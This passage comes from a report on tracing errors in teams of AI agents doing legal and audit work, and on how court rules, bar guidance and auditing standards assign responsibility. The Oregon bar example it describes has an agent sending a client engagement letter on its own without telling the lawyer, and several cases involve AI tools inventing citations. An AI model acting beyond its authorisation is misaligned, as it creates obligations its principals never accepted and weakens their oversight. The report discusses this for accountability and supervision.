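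The same experiments suggest that software may miss errors caused by people. In one planted fault, a parent pressed the clinical team to exceed the treatment limits. Agents using the full method got none of the 50 runs with this fault right with one of the three models, and five right with another. A tool with this weakness might attribute an error to the extractor when the cause was the client's staff uploading the amendments as loose files.

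### How much of the chain survives

After finding the faulty step, the investigator also needs to know who or what set it in motion. Each action has a chain of responsibility, which runs from whatever carried it out back to the person who started the job. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves these chains. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the log preserves the whole chain. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links the log preserves, counting back from the action to the first break.

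Consider four actions in the lease job:

| Action | Full chain | Links in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file for lease 212 | File tool, extractor, orchestrator, professional | 2 of 4 |
| Calculate the total | Calculator, orchestrator, professional | 3 of 3 |
| Draft the memo | Writer, orchestrator, professional | 3 of 3 |
| Check the memo | Critic, orchestrator, professional | 1 of 3 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 50 per cent. The depth is (2 + 3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 links, which means little unless it is compared with the 3.25 that a perfect log would give.

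A log can score high on completeness and still lack the record an investigator needs. If it preserves the whole chain for 399 of 400 file openings but loses it for lease 212, completeness is 99.75 per cent and the investigation still can't proceed. A complete chain also shows only who asked for an action, not whether the request was sensible. The measures are most useful before anything goes wrong, when a firm can trace a few randomly chosen actions back to a person and see where the chain breaks.

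Breaks in the chain of delegation tend to come near the human end. Nian and colleagues' logging tool recorded the immediate actor more reliably than the earlier delegations. They acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and that all their evidence comes from open-source projects and tools they built themselves.

### Technical cause and legal fault

An event is a technical cause of an error if the error would not have happened had the event gone differently. Legal fault belongs to a person or firm that owed a duty and failed to meet it. A perfect trace can establish the cause, but deciding on fault also requires evidence about what people knew, what they had promised and what a competent professional would have done.

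| What the trace shows | Technical cause | Question about people |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor received both files and used one | The extractor's model | Did the firm test it on amended leases? |
| The scan produced no text | The document reader | Did the vendor disclose this weakness, and did the firm look for blank pages? |
| The orchestrator listed one file per lease | The orchestrator's plan | Who wrote or approved its instructions? |
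| The critic saw only the table | The design of the check | Who decided that this was enough? |

An error can have a technical cause without anyone being legally at fault. If the firm tested the document reader on thousands of scans and it failed on a smudge that nobody could have expected, perhaps nobody was careless. A person can also be at fault when the system worked correctly, as when an auditor misunderstands a correct summary.

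Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which finds the agent that produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which finds the person who authorised it. Principal attribution can fail even when causal attribution succeeds. If five teams run their agents through one shared account, the trace may show that an extractor made the mistake but not whose extractor it was. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and a named owner. They also recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance, because some failures have no decisive step and result from several reasonable actions combined. For example, an extractor may shorten a break clause and a writer may then shorten it again.

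The retailer may not care much which agent failed, because the firm is responsible for all of them. But the retailer would need the trace if it had to prove that the firm was careless. The firm needs to know which agent failed so that it can repair the system, show that it took care, or recover money from a vendor.

### Why the evidence may be missing

One way to test whether a step caused a failure is to correct it and rerun the job from there. Chen and colleagues did this and identified the right step in 33.3 per cent of cases, only three percentage points more than from the trace alone. They checked just the three steps after each correction, because over longer stretches random variation and unrelated mistakes obscured its effect.

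As Reid and colleagues note, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If the lease system found the amendment in 6 of 20 re-runs with its original instructions, and in 19 of 20 when the orchestrator explicitly asked for amendments, that would be good evidence that the instructions mattered. A single success with the new instructions would prove little, since the system succeeds 30 per cent of the time without them. The test also requires the original files, prompts and model, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model.

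Errors in professional work may go unnoticed for years, which makes them harder to trace. The retailer might not notice the wrong rent until it had budgeted on it for several years. Documentation rules, such as those for audits, may require a firm to keep its working papers but not clearly cover every message between agents. A firm that deletes traces after a few months could still have the signed memo but be unable to explain how the error got into it.

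Keeping everything creates a different risk, because the traces would contain the retailer's leases, and in other jobs they could hold privileged legal advice or medical records. Nian and colleagues recognise that full records can conflict with data protection rules against keeping more personal data than necessary. One compromise is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file an agent opens. For lease 212, the firm could then prove that the extractor never opened the amendment, without keeping another copy of it. The firm would still need the text of the instructions to find out why.

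The firm may not have the trace. A vendor that runs the agents on its own computers might give the firm only the outputs, and the vendor's suppliers might hold other parts of the record. Nian and colleagues list joining such partial traces as an unsolved problem. They also describe a way to recover some information without logs, by hiding statistical marks in the text that each agent generates. In tests with four to six agents, this method matched 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. The vendor would have to build in the marks beforehand, and they show only which agent wrote each passage, so in the lease memo they would identify the writer, which accurately copied a total that was already wrong.

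## Lawyers' duties of supervision and candour

A judge who finds a false statement in a court filing rarely needs a trace to decide who is responsible, because the rules hold the lawyers who presented the filing responsible, however many people or agents worked on it. The best-known sanctions concern invented or misquoted cases, which a judge can confirm in minutes, so the decisions are a better guide to that kind of error than to errors like the lease 212 error.

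### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 covers most papers that lawyers file in civil cases in the United States federal courts. It works like this:

1. At least one lawyer in the case must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. The court must strike out an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.
2. By signing, filing or later relying on the paper, a lawyer certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". To the best of her knowledge, its legal arguments must have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims must have evidence behind them or be likely to after further investigation.
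3. An opponent who objects must first serve a motion for sanctions on the lawyer, who has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge who acts on her own initiative gives no such grace period, but must order the lawyer to explain herself first.
4. The judge may then sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible, but only as far as is needed to deter a repetition.

A lawyer can't hand this duty to a colleague. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court treated the signer's responsibility as personal and nondelegable, and held that judges could sanction only the individual signer under the rule, not the signer's firm. Since a 1993 amendment, a firm normally shares responsibility for a breach by its partners, associates and employees. Those categories don't include an AI agent, but they do include the lawyer who files its work, so the firm normally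 shares responsibility for that lawyer's breach.

Under a "reasonable inquiry" standard, some errors are much harder to excuse than others. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, so a lawyer who cites one that doesn't exist has almost no defence. Suppose instead the retailer sues over its leases and its lawyer files the total from the memo. The original version of lease 212 gives that figure some support, so the judge would have to decide whether a reasonable lawyer would have looked for amendments. Checking twenty files might be enough if the firm had tested its extractor on amended leases, but not if the lawyer knew there were loose scans in the folder.

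Discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange documents and information, involves reading large numbers of files, which is work that suits agents. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery, but Rule 26(g) requires a similar signature, and a judge must impose a sanction if a lawyer violates that rule without substantial justification.

Under a New York state court rule in force since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other fictitious AI-generated material, according to Legal AI Governance's *New York*. If judges apply this literally, a lawyer who files one invented case could break the rule even after making a reasonable check that would satisfy federal Rule 11.

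### The conduct rules behind the signature

A lawyer can lose her licence for breaking her state's version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, and four of those rules matter most here.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. Lawyers should also keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, under wording added to a comment on the rule in 2012.

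Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and requires her to correct any material false statement she has already made. "Knowingly" means that she actually knew, though a disciplinary panel can infer this from the circumstances. A lawyer who files an agent's invented case without looking it up has probably broken Rule 1.1, but she may not have broken Rule 3.3 yet. Her position changes when the other side tells her it can't find the case. If she learns that the case is invented and leaves it in the filing, she is misleading the court.

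Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to set up measures, such as training and review procedures, that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A direct supervisor has a similar duty towards each lawyer she supervises. She also answers for another lawyer's breach if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

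Rule 5.3 gives lawyers nearly the same duties when they supervise people who are not lawyers. Together, Rules 5.1 and 5.3 partly answer Thompson's objection to blaming one person for the work of many, because a regulator can ask about the partner who set the two-day timetable for the lease memo as well as the lawyer who signed it.

It is less clear how Rule 5.3 applies to an agent. When the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title in 2012, it also added a comment on outside services such as investigators, companies that manage or scan documents, and internet storage. How much supervision these services need depends on factors such as the provider's experience and reputation and the contract terms that protect client information. The rule still refers to a nonlawyer whom the lawyer employs, retains or is associated with, and to "the person's conduct". This leaves a gap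 for agents, as Meyers and Adler point out, because the rule describes a person and the comment describes a company that supplies a service.

The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. A lawyer doesn't have to become an expert, but she needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and she has to check its output. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a tool designed for legal practice may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it. The Mississippi bar has copied this passage word for word, but a commentator in the National Law Review criticises it, arguing that the main risk of the technology is "plausible falsehood". The error rates that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools support the criticism. A lawyer's good experience with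 a tool is also weak evidence of its reliability if she never looked for its mistakes.

### What state bars told lawyers about agents in 2026

Opinion 512 was written for tools that answer a question and stop, but in 2026 several state bars addressed tools that take actions. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a formal opinion approved in February, comes closest to describing an agent team, though it covers marketing and client intake, not court work. In its example, a lawyer gives a system the goal of engaging a person as a client. The system creates one agent to collect the person's details, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to update the firm's records. One of these agents may decide that sending the letter would help and do so without telling the lawyer.

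In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the letter could give the lawyer a client she never agreed to represent. The bar advises firms to have the system notify a responsible lawyer whenever an exchange might have this effect, and to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions. It also tells lawyers to investigate any third-party software that a vendor's product depends on.

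The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) is more specific about daily practice. It says a firm should define in writing what an agent may do alone, require a documented human review before "any action", and audit the agent's logs regularly. The bar's examples of actions are emails, filings and calendar entries, so a more workable reading is that a person must approve whatever has an effect outside the system. A literal reading would stop the lease team each time the extractor opened a file. The bar also warns that an opponent may be able to obtain prompts and logs in litigation, so a detailed trace can become evidence for or against a firm's claim that it took care.

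The same guidance reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents, proposed by Steven Cordero. Under the first, an agent should accept prompts only from the attorney, and under the ninth, it should not rely on sources created by other AI unless the attorney expressly directs it to. An ordinary agent team breaks the first because every agent below the orchestrator takes instructions from another agent. It would also break the ninth unless the attorney had approved each handoff. The Alabama bar presents the list as one author's proposal, but the decision to include it suggests the drafters had a single agent in mind.

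California has produced the most detailed limits. Its Supreme Court asked the state bar in August 2025 to consider agentic AI specifically. The revised guidance, which Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, put to the bar's trustees in May, contains these restrictions:

- An agent may not make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer.
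- It may not file documents on its own, communicate with the court or make representations for the lawyer.
- It may not send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review.

Lawyers must provide more oversight for systems with more autonomy and reassess them as models change. The guidance mentions teams of agents only once, to warn that they can compound a bias.

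The trustees approved the guidance, but it is not binding. The bar has also proposed changes to the official comments on six conduct rules, but these are weaker on agents. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* points out that the term "agentic AI" appears nowhere in the draft. Under California's rules, comments explain the rules and are not themselves a basis for discipline.

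California's redrafting of one proposed comment shows how hard it is to word a duty to verify. The March version, which Backer (2026) reproduces, would have required a lawyer using AI to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment". LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) described this as a duty to verify every output, which for an agent team could include each of the 400 rows in the extractor's table. In June, after public comments, the bar's ethics committee replaced this wording. The new version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires the lawyer to exercise professional judgment about all aspects of the use, including inputs and outputs, but expressly requires verification only of cited legal authorities.

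The June version is more realistic, and it fits the errors that have embarrassed the courts. It would give little specific help with lease 212, where the wrong figure is a fact from a client's file. The proposals are not final, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for another round of comment until 12 January 2027.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October 2026, includes a separate guideline on agents, 9E, entitled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The title groups systems by what a lawyer has allowed them to do, whatever technology they use. The guidelines advise lawyers on existing duties and do not amend New York's conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) explains.

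Florida's proposed opinion would keep agents out of depositions and negotiations. According to Robert, it also gives the example of a system that manages a lawyer's calendar by assigning a team of agents to read her emails, record her meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. The opinion would have lawyers tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program. A final vote is unlikely before spring 2027.

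These differences between states have prompted calls for a common rule. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework built into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

### Does the lawyer supervise the agent or its vendor?

The bars agree that the lawyer is responsible for the result, but on different grounds. Alabama's guidance treats AI as a nonlawyer assistant, which the lawyer must supervise like a paralegal. According to RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Florida took the same approach to generative AI in 2024. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) interprets Oregon's opinion as requiring the lawyer to supervise the company that provides the agent. California relies on the duty of competence, which a footnote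 in its guidance says requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents".

Whether the lawyer had to supervise the vendor or the agent could matter in the case of the unwanted engagement letter. If she had to supervise only the vendor, she could defend herself by showing that she had checked its references, security and contract. If she had to supervise the agent, a regulator would also ask what instructions it had and who approved the letter. A firm could choose its vendor carefully and still let an agent send letters that nobody at the firm had read.

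Reading Rule 5.3 as a vendor-only duty has a second weakness. A firm can build its own agents on a downloaded open-weight model, with no outside company providing the service. Those agents would need at least as much supervision as a vendor's, but under this reading the rule would hardly apply to them.

The comparison with an assistant is also flawed. A supervisor gets to know a paralegal, but an agent may behave differently after the vendor changes the model. The lawyer may not know about the change unless the vendor tells her, and she needs the vendor's help to find out what the system records, so supervising the agent well depends partly on supervising the vendor.

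Oregon's opinion is less one-sided than NWSidebar's summary suggests. It applies Rule 5.3 to vendors of chatbot services, but it also relies on the lawyer's supervisory responsibilities under that rule when it advises her to approve an agent's autonomous actions. It calls for greater care in supervising agents because they act independently. New York avoids choosing between vendors and automated systems by naming "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" in the title of guideline 9D.

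In practice, a careful lawyer would do much the same in all these states. The disagreement matters more to a regulator deciding which rule to charge her under. California's answer is the simplest, because nobody has to decide whether software can count as a person or an assistant. But it relies on the duty of competence, which falls mainly on the individual lawyer, whereas Rules 5.1 and 5.3 also apply to the managers who bought the system and decided how people would use it. The proposed comment on Rule 5.1 would help, since it calls for managers to make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI.

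### Unverified work that passed through several hands

None of the court decisions discussed here concerns a team of AI agents. The closest is *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in a federal court in California, because unverified work passed along a chain in which each recipient trusted the sender.

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the policyholder. A lawyer at Ellis George used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. They did not know he had used AI, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

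The special master, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle part of the case, found the problem when he tried to look up the authorities. He asked about two of them. The lawyers filed a new version without those two but did not go back to the outline they had come from, and the new version still contained at least half a dozen errors from that outline. A firm could make the same mistake with an agent team by fixing the one rent a client complains about without checking the rest of the extractor's table.

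The special master struck out the brief, refused the order the client had wanted and made the two firms pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs. He found that the lawyers' collective conduct amounted to bad faith. The first lawyer had passed on research without saying that AI had generated it, and the others had filed it without checking. He imposed no penalty on any individual because he thought their admissions were full and sincere.

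Like the writer in the lease team, the receiving lawyers worked faithfully from a faulty input. Unlike that agent, they could have looked up the cases or asked their colleague how he had found them. *Lacey* gives lawyers no reason to expect to be excused because the previous step looked finished. It also casts doubt on the idea that legal tools need less checking. Two of the three tools were legal research products, although the source of each false citation is unclear.

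Three other American cases divide the work differently:

| Case | Who produced the false citations | Who signed or filed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for cases | A colleague, who read none of the cases | $5,000, shared by both lawyers and their firm |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | A lawyer who used his firm's own AI platform | The same lawyer and two others, who had not read the filing | $3,000 for the drafter, who also lost permission to appear in the case, and $1,000 for each of the others |
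| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | A partner who added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts | The colleague, with the practice leader's name also in the signature block | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar for all three |

Rule 11 made each lawyer in *Wadsworth* personally responsible for what they signed, so the judge fined the two who had not read the filing. He fined the drafter more for including the false citations. In *Mata*, the lawyers made things worse by continuing to defend the cases they had cited after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. The judge found bad faith in that conduct as well as in the original filing.

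*Johnson* is the most useful of the three cases for thinking about supervision. The colleague had drafted the motions but did not check what the partner added, and the practice leader did not check the citations either. Each could point to an experienced lawyer who had handled the document, much as an agent team's output may arrive already approved by a critic agent. The judge held all three lawyers responsible. The motions concerned discovery, so she used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct instead of Rule 11. Because she thought fines had failed to deter other lawyers, she removed the three from the case and required them to show her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in their other cases.

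She did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI, required approval for its use, and investigated thoroughly once the problem came out. In *Lacey*, by contrast, the firms paid and the individuals were not penalised. The difference makes sense because the lawyers in *Johnson* ignored precautions that their firm had taken, whereas in *Lacey* neither firm's process caught the problem when work passed between them.

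An error by an agent team could resemble either case. If a lawyer skips a control point, *Johnson* suggests that she should be sanctioned. If the firm built a system in which nobody could see that an amendment was missing, *Lacey* is the better model, because sanctioning only the signer would not fix the cause. Rule 11 allows a judge to sanction both the lawyer and the firm.

By 2026, licensing bodies were bringing their own cases. The California bar publicised three disciplinary matters over fabricated legal authorities in April, according to Mohebbi and Brewer. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that in July a judge of the state's disciplinary court explained why she had refused to move a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent cases into an alternative programme, saying she doubted there could be any grounds for it. Alabama's Supreme Court decided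 *Ibach v. Stewart* in spring 2026, and the state bar now cites it as a warning alongside *Mata* and *Johnson*.

### The English position

England has no direct equivalent of Rule 11, but solicitors and barristers owe similar duties under their professional codes. A solicitor must not mislead the court or allow others to do so. If she supervises others, she remains accountable for the work she carries out through them and must supervise it effectively. A barrister is personally responsible for her work and must use her own judgment whatever her client or instructing solicitor thinks. A court can order either to pay costs wasted by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct.

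The leading decision is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the Divisional Court of the High Court heard together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* in 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister drafted a claim about a homeless man's housing and cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre that had instructed her put the claim forward. When the council's lawyers asked for the cases, the law centre dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The judge who first heard the case ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

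The Divisional Court saw only two explanations for the barrister's conduct. Either she had deliberately included false citations, or she had used AI and untruthfully denied it. Both would meet the threshold for contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her training and supervision. They referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

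In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court did not find that the solicitor had known this, so it did not treat the case as contempt, but it referred him to his regulator. The court considered it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research.

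The court said that a lawyer must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, whether she did the research or relies on someone who did. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility when relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister. Because the duty falls on whoever uses the work, it makes little difference whether an agent counts as an assistant, and the court's approach avoids most of the American debate about agents and vendors. Applied to an agent team, the duty would cover a false citation from any agent in the chain.

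The judges also called on managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical and effective measures, and warned that future hearings would examine whether those leaders had met their responsibilities. The warning did not end the problem, as the two solicitors in the small claims matter of April 2026 showed.

### Who catches errors after filing

In *Mata*, *Johnson* and *Ayinde*, the opponent's lawyers noticed the false citations. Opposing lawyers are well placed to notice errors because they have to answer the arguments and they gain if one fails. They may also have different evidence. If the retailer sued its landlord over lease 212, the landlord's lawyer would know the true rent without having seen the extractor's table, so she could catch an error that every agent and the retailer's own lawyer had missed.

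Opposing lawyers can also miss false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. It fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because that side's lawyers had not told the court about the false citations and seemed not to have noticed them.

Rule 3.3 does not clearly require a lawyer to point out an opponent's false statements, since the duty to correct applies to statements the lawyer made herself. Virginia has tried to settle the question with a proposed ethics opinion. According to the Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026), the opinion addresses whether the duties of diligence and competence require a lawyer to identify misstatements of law or fact in an opponent's filing and tell the court. It also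 sets out factors for deciding when she must report the opponent to the bar for filing AI-generated misstatements. The bar took comments until July 2026.

There is a good argument for applying the duty to legal authorities. A competent lawyer already reads the cases cited against her client, so she will usually discover if one doesn't exist, and telling the court helps her client. The objection is that the careful side would pay for the careless side's errors. If agents let a firm produce long briefs cheaply, its opponent might spend many billable hours checking them. A court can use sanctions to make the firm repay some of that cost, but only after the opponent's client has paid for the work. The duty is harder to defend for facts, because the opponent may not have access to the files that would expose a mistake.

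The Model Rules also require a lawyer to report another lawyer's breach if she knows of it and it raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. Virginia's rule applies when she has "reliable information" about the breach, rather than knowledge of it. A single wrong citation that is promptly corrected would probably not have to be reported under either rule. Refusing to withdraw an invented case after a warning might have to be, because it suggests dishonesty. In England, solicitors must report facts that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach by another solicitor.

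Judges are the last check on false citations, and they can miss them too. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two invented cases. The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal, and the appeal court threw out the order in the summer of 2025. That same summer, two federal judges withdrew decisions that contained false material after lawyers pointed out errors. An intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and both drafts had gone out before the judges' usual reviews were complete. The special master in *Lacey* admitted that he had found the false authorities persuasive and had nearly included them in an order.

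Much of a lawyer's work never gets even these checks. Nobody files the lease memo in court, so no opponent reads it and no judge looks up its sources. Rules 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3 still apply, but a regulator is unlikely to learn of a breach until the client discovers the higher rent and complains.

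## Auditors' and accountants' duties

Auditors leave more evidence of their work than most lawyers do. They must keep a file that an inspector can open years later, and their firms must run a quality system that covers every audit. These rules were written mostly with people in mind, and AI agents now do part of the testing.

An audit opinion says whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or omission big enough to influence someone who relies on them. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and the FRC issues the UK's versions. For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress established, writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. The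 two sets cover much the same ground:

| Subject | International | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's role and supervision | ISA 220 | AS 1201 |
| Audit evidence | ISA 500 | AS 1105 |
| The audit file | ISA 230 | AS 1215 |
| The firm's quality system | ISQM 1 | QC 1000 |
| Other audit firms | ISA 600 | AS 1201, AS 1206 |
| Specialists | ISA 620 | AS 1201, AS 1210 |

### What the engagement partner must do

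ISA 220 makes the engagement partner alone responsible overall for the quality of an audit. She can assign work to others, but she must be involved enough throughout to assess whether their significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. She reviews the file at suitable points. Before dating the report, she must determine that the team has enough suitable evidence and that she was sufficiently involved. A partner who first looked at the lease work after the agents had finished it would struggle to show that she was.

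AS 1201 defines the engagement partner as "the member of the engagement team with primary responsibility for the audit", and the PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) repeats the phrase. The partner, or someone helping her supervise, must explain to team members what their tasks are for, tell them to raise significant issues, and check that their results support their conclusions. How closely she supervises depends partly on the risk of misstatement and on each person's knowledge, skill and ability.

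ISA 220 defines the engagement team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures. An AI agent that extracts information from leases is not an individual, so it falls outside the team. Formally, the junior auditor who launched the agent read the leases, and the partner supervises the junior. The partner may check the work less because she knows the junior is careful, even though the junior never opened a lease. The guidance attached to ISA 220 does list automation bias among the things that can weaken an auditor's scepticism.

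An auditor would also see lease 212 differently from a lawyer. If the retailer's other shops pay similar rents, it spends about £48 million a year on rent, and an error of £240,000 would probably not be material. But if the auditor sets the materiality threshold at £2 million, and the twelve extra documents in the folder are all amendments with the same effect, the shortfall is £2.88 million before discounting future rents, which could make the accounts materially wrong. So an auditor who finds one error has to check whether the same cause produced others. This matters more with an extractor than with a tired trainee, who may miss one amendment, because an extractor that ignores loose amendments will probably ignore them in every folder at every client.

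### Evidence and the audit file

AS 1105 requires the auditor to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence to support her opinion. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. If the company produced the information, the auditor has to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over it.

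The extractor's table adds no evidence, because it only summarises leases that the retailer supplied. Even a perfect extractor can't make up for leases missing from the folder, but a letter from the landlord confirming the rent could, because it comes from someone other than the retailer.

In August 2024 the SEC approved new PCAOB requirements for technology-assisted analysis, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. One covers electronic information, such as bank data, that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The auditor has to understand how the company handled the data and test either whether anyone changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. The same requirement would apply to outside records that reach the auditor through a client's agents, as in EY's pilot.

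AS 1215 requires the audit file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. If a test involved inspecting documents, the file must identify them. This rule may be the most useful in the standard for an agent team. If an extraction agent opened only 400 of the 412 documents in a folder, a list of the files it opened would show the gap, while a note saying "all leases reviewed" would hide it.

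The partner and other supervisors must finish reviewing the file before the firm releases its report. Under amendments the SEC (2024) approved, the firm then has 14 days instead of 45 to assemble the final file. After that, the firm can add to the file but can't delete anything from it, and must keep it for seven years.

None of this clearly requires a firm to keep the agents' traces, because an experienced auditor can usually understand a test from its purpose, the items tested and the results. The ban on deletion may even encourage firms to leave traces out of the file, since a trace in the file would stay there for seven years and an inspector could read it.

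### Quality control across the firm

In addition to the partner's duties on each audit, ISQM 1 sets duties for the firm as a whole. Since December 2022 it has required firms to set quality objectives, identify what could prevent them from meeting those objectives, respond to these risks and monitor the results. The chief executive or managing partner has ultimate responsibility for this process. Two of the objectives are that the firm's technology and the resources it buys from outside suppliers are appropriate for its audits. Under the standard's guidance, a firm may prohibit the use of a tool until it has determined that the tool works properly and has approved it.

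QC 1000 is the American counterpart for listed companies. It largely aligns with the international rules, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC approves PCAOB system of quality control*. The PCAOB adopted it in May 2024, later postponed it by a year, and amended it in September 2026. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, as the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* confirms. The PCAOB's older interim standards remain in force until then.

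The 2024 text of the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* makes a firm's highest-ranking executive ultimately responsible for the quality system and requires that executive to certify an annual report on it to the regulator. Firms must have policies to ensure that their technology has the capacity, integrity, resilience, availability, reliability and security that audits need. Partners must understand how their teams use technology to obtain and evaluate evidence. A firm must also look for the root cause of every deficiency in its quality system. For work done by an agent team, this would require much of the information in a trace.

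Those requirements treat agents as technology, but different rules could apply if a vendor did the work. The standard requires the firm to properly supervise "other participants", which include outside organisations that assist with an audit. A vendor that ran the lease agents itself and returned finished workpapers might be one of these. If the vendor instead sold the firm the same agents as software, they could make the same mistakes, but the vendor would be a "third-party provider" and the firm would have to understand how it develops and maintains the product.

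Another weakness in the definition of a third-party provider is that it covers only resources designed specifically for use in audits or to help run the quality system. A general-purpose language model is designed for neither purpose, so on a literal reading the firm would have to understand how an audit application is developed but not how the model inside it is developed. The rule on reliability still applies to the whole tool, but the firm can meet it only by testing because it can't inspect the model.

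In their August 2026 questions and answers, PCAOB staff suggest that integrity and reliability may matter more than the other four qualities for AI tools used on audits. The staff also allow firms to write one set of policies for a group of tools that share a feature, such as the use of AI. Shared policies are sensible for passwords and data storage, but less so for preventing errors, because a tool that summarises minutes and one that calculates lease liabilities go wrong in different ways.

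In another answer, the staff say that limited evidence that an automated part of the quality system works, such as "a test of one", may be enough if the firm has tested the general controls over its computer systems and found them effective. This is reasonable for ordinary code, which treats the same input the same way every time. A single test would be poor evidence that a critic agent reviewing workpapers is reliable, because a language model can pass a workpaper one day and reject the same one the next. The staff also say that a firm would generally keep evidence for each relevant outcome of an automated check, which is much harder when the output is free text than when there are only two outcomes.

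The PCAOB (2026) reduced several requirements in the September amendments. Two of these changes affect AI tools:

- Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies no longer need an independent outsider to evaluate how they judged their own quality systems. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* quotes an objector who saw no "obvious case for rescission", least of all for firms that audit more than 500. Without this role, the standard requires nobody outside the firm to question its view that its AI tools are good enough, though PCAOB inspectors still can.
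- Firms have to keep records of the quality system for five years instead of seven. In the sixth year after an audit, the file may still say that the team used an approved tool, while the firm may have thrown away the record of why it approved the tool. It would have to keep that record longer if it also counted as documentation of the audit.

### Technology on the regulators' agendas

QC 1000 is the newest of the PCAOB's major standards, and the board has no plan yet for a standard on AI. Its November 2026 agenda lists "Data and Technology" as a research project, which could lead to a new standard, staff guidance or more research. The board's project on fraud may also consider how technology affects the auditor's work. Staff plan guidance on companies' and auditors' use of "super intelligence", a term the agenda doesn't define.

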